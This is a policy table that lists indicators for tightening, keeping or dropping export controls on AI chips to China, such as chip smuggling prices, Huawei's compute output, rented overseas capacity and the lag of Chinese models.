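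| Indicator | Latest reading | Tighten | Keep | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's share of AI compute | About 10% since 2022 | Rises through smuggled or rented American chips | Stays near 10% or falls | Rises mainly through Chinese-made chips |
| Chips rented abroad | About 1 million H100 equivalents, very uncertain | Keeps growing after February 2027 | Falls, and China does not make up the loss at home | Customers move to sites with comparable non-American chips |
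| Price of smuggled chips in China | Up to 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price | Falls because more chips are getting through | Stays high | Falls because buyers prefer domestic chips |
| Huawei's output of compute | Under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 | Grows with foreign memory or tools that the coalition could withhold | Stays at a few per cent | Meets Chinese demand and supplies large exports |
| Lag of the best Chinese models | About 6 to 8 months | Shrinks while developers use restricted chips | Holds steady or grows | Almost disappears, with models trained on Chinese chips |
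| Hardware traces in published weights | Blackwell in six models from four companies | Blackwell appears in models started after February 2027 | Mostly older Nvidia chips | Independent tests confirm that leading models used Chinese chips |
| Cost to suppliers in the coalition | $130 billion in lost market value in the New York Fed study | Low, while chips still leak | Other customers replace most lost sales | High and lasting, with no measurable reduction in China's compute |
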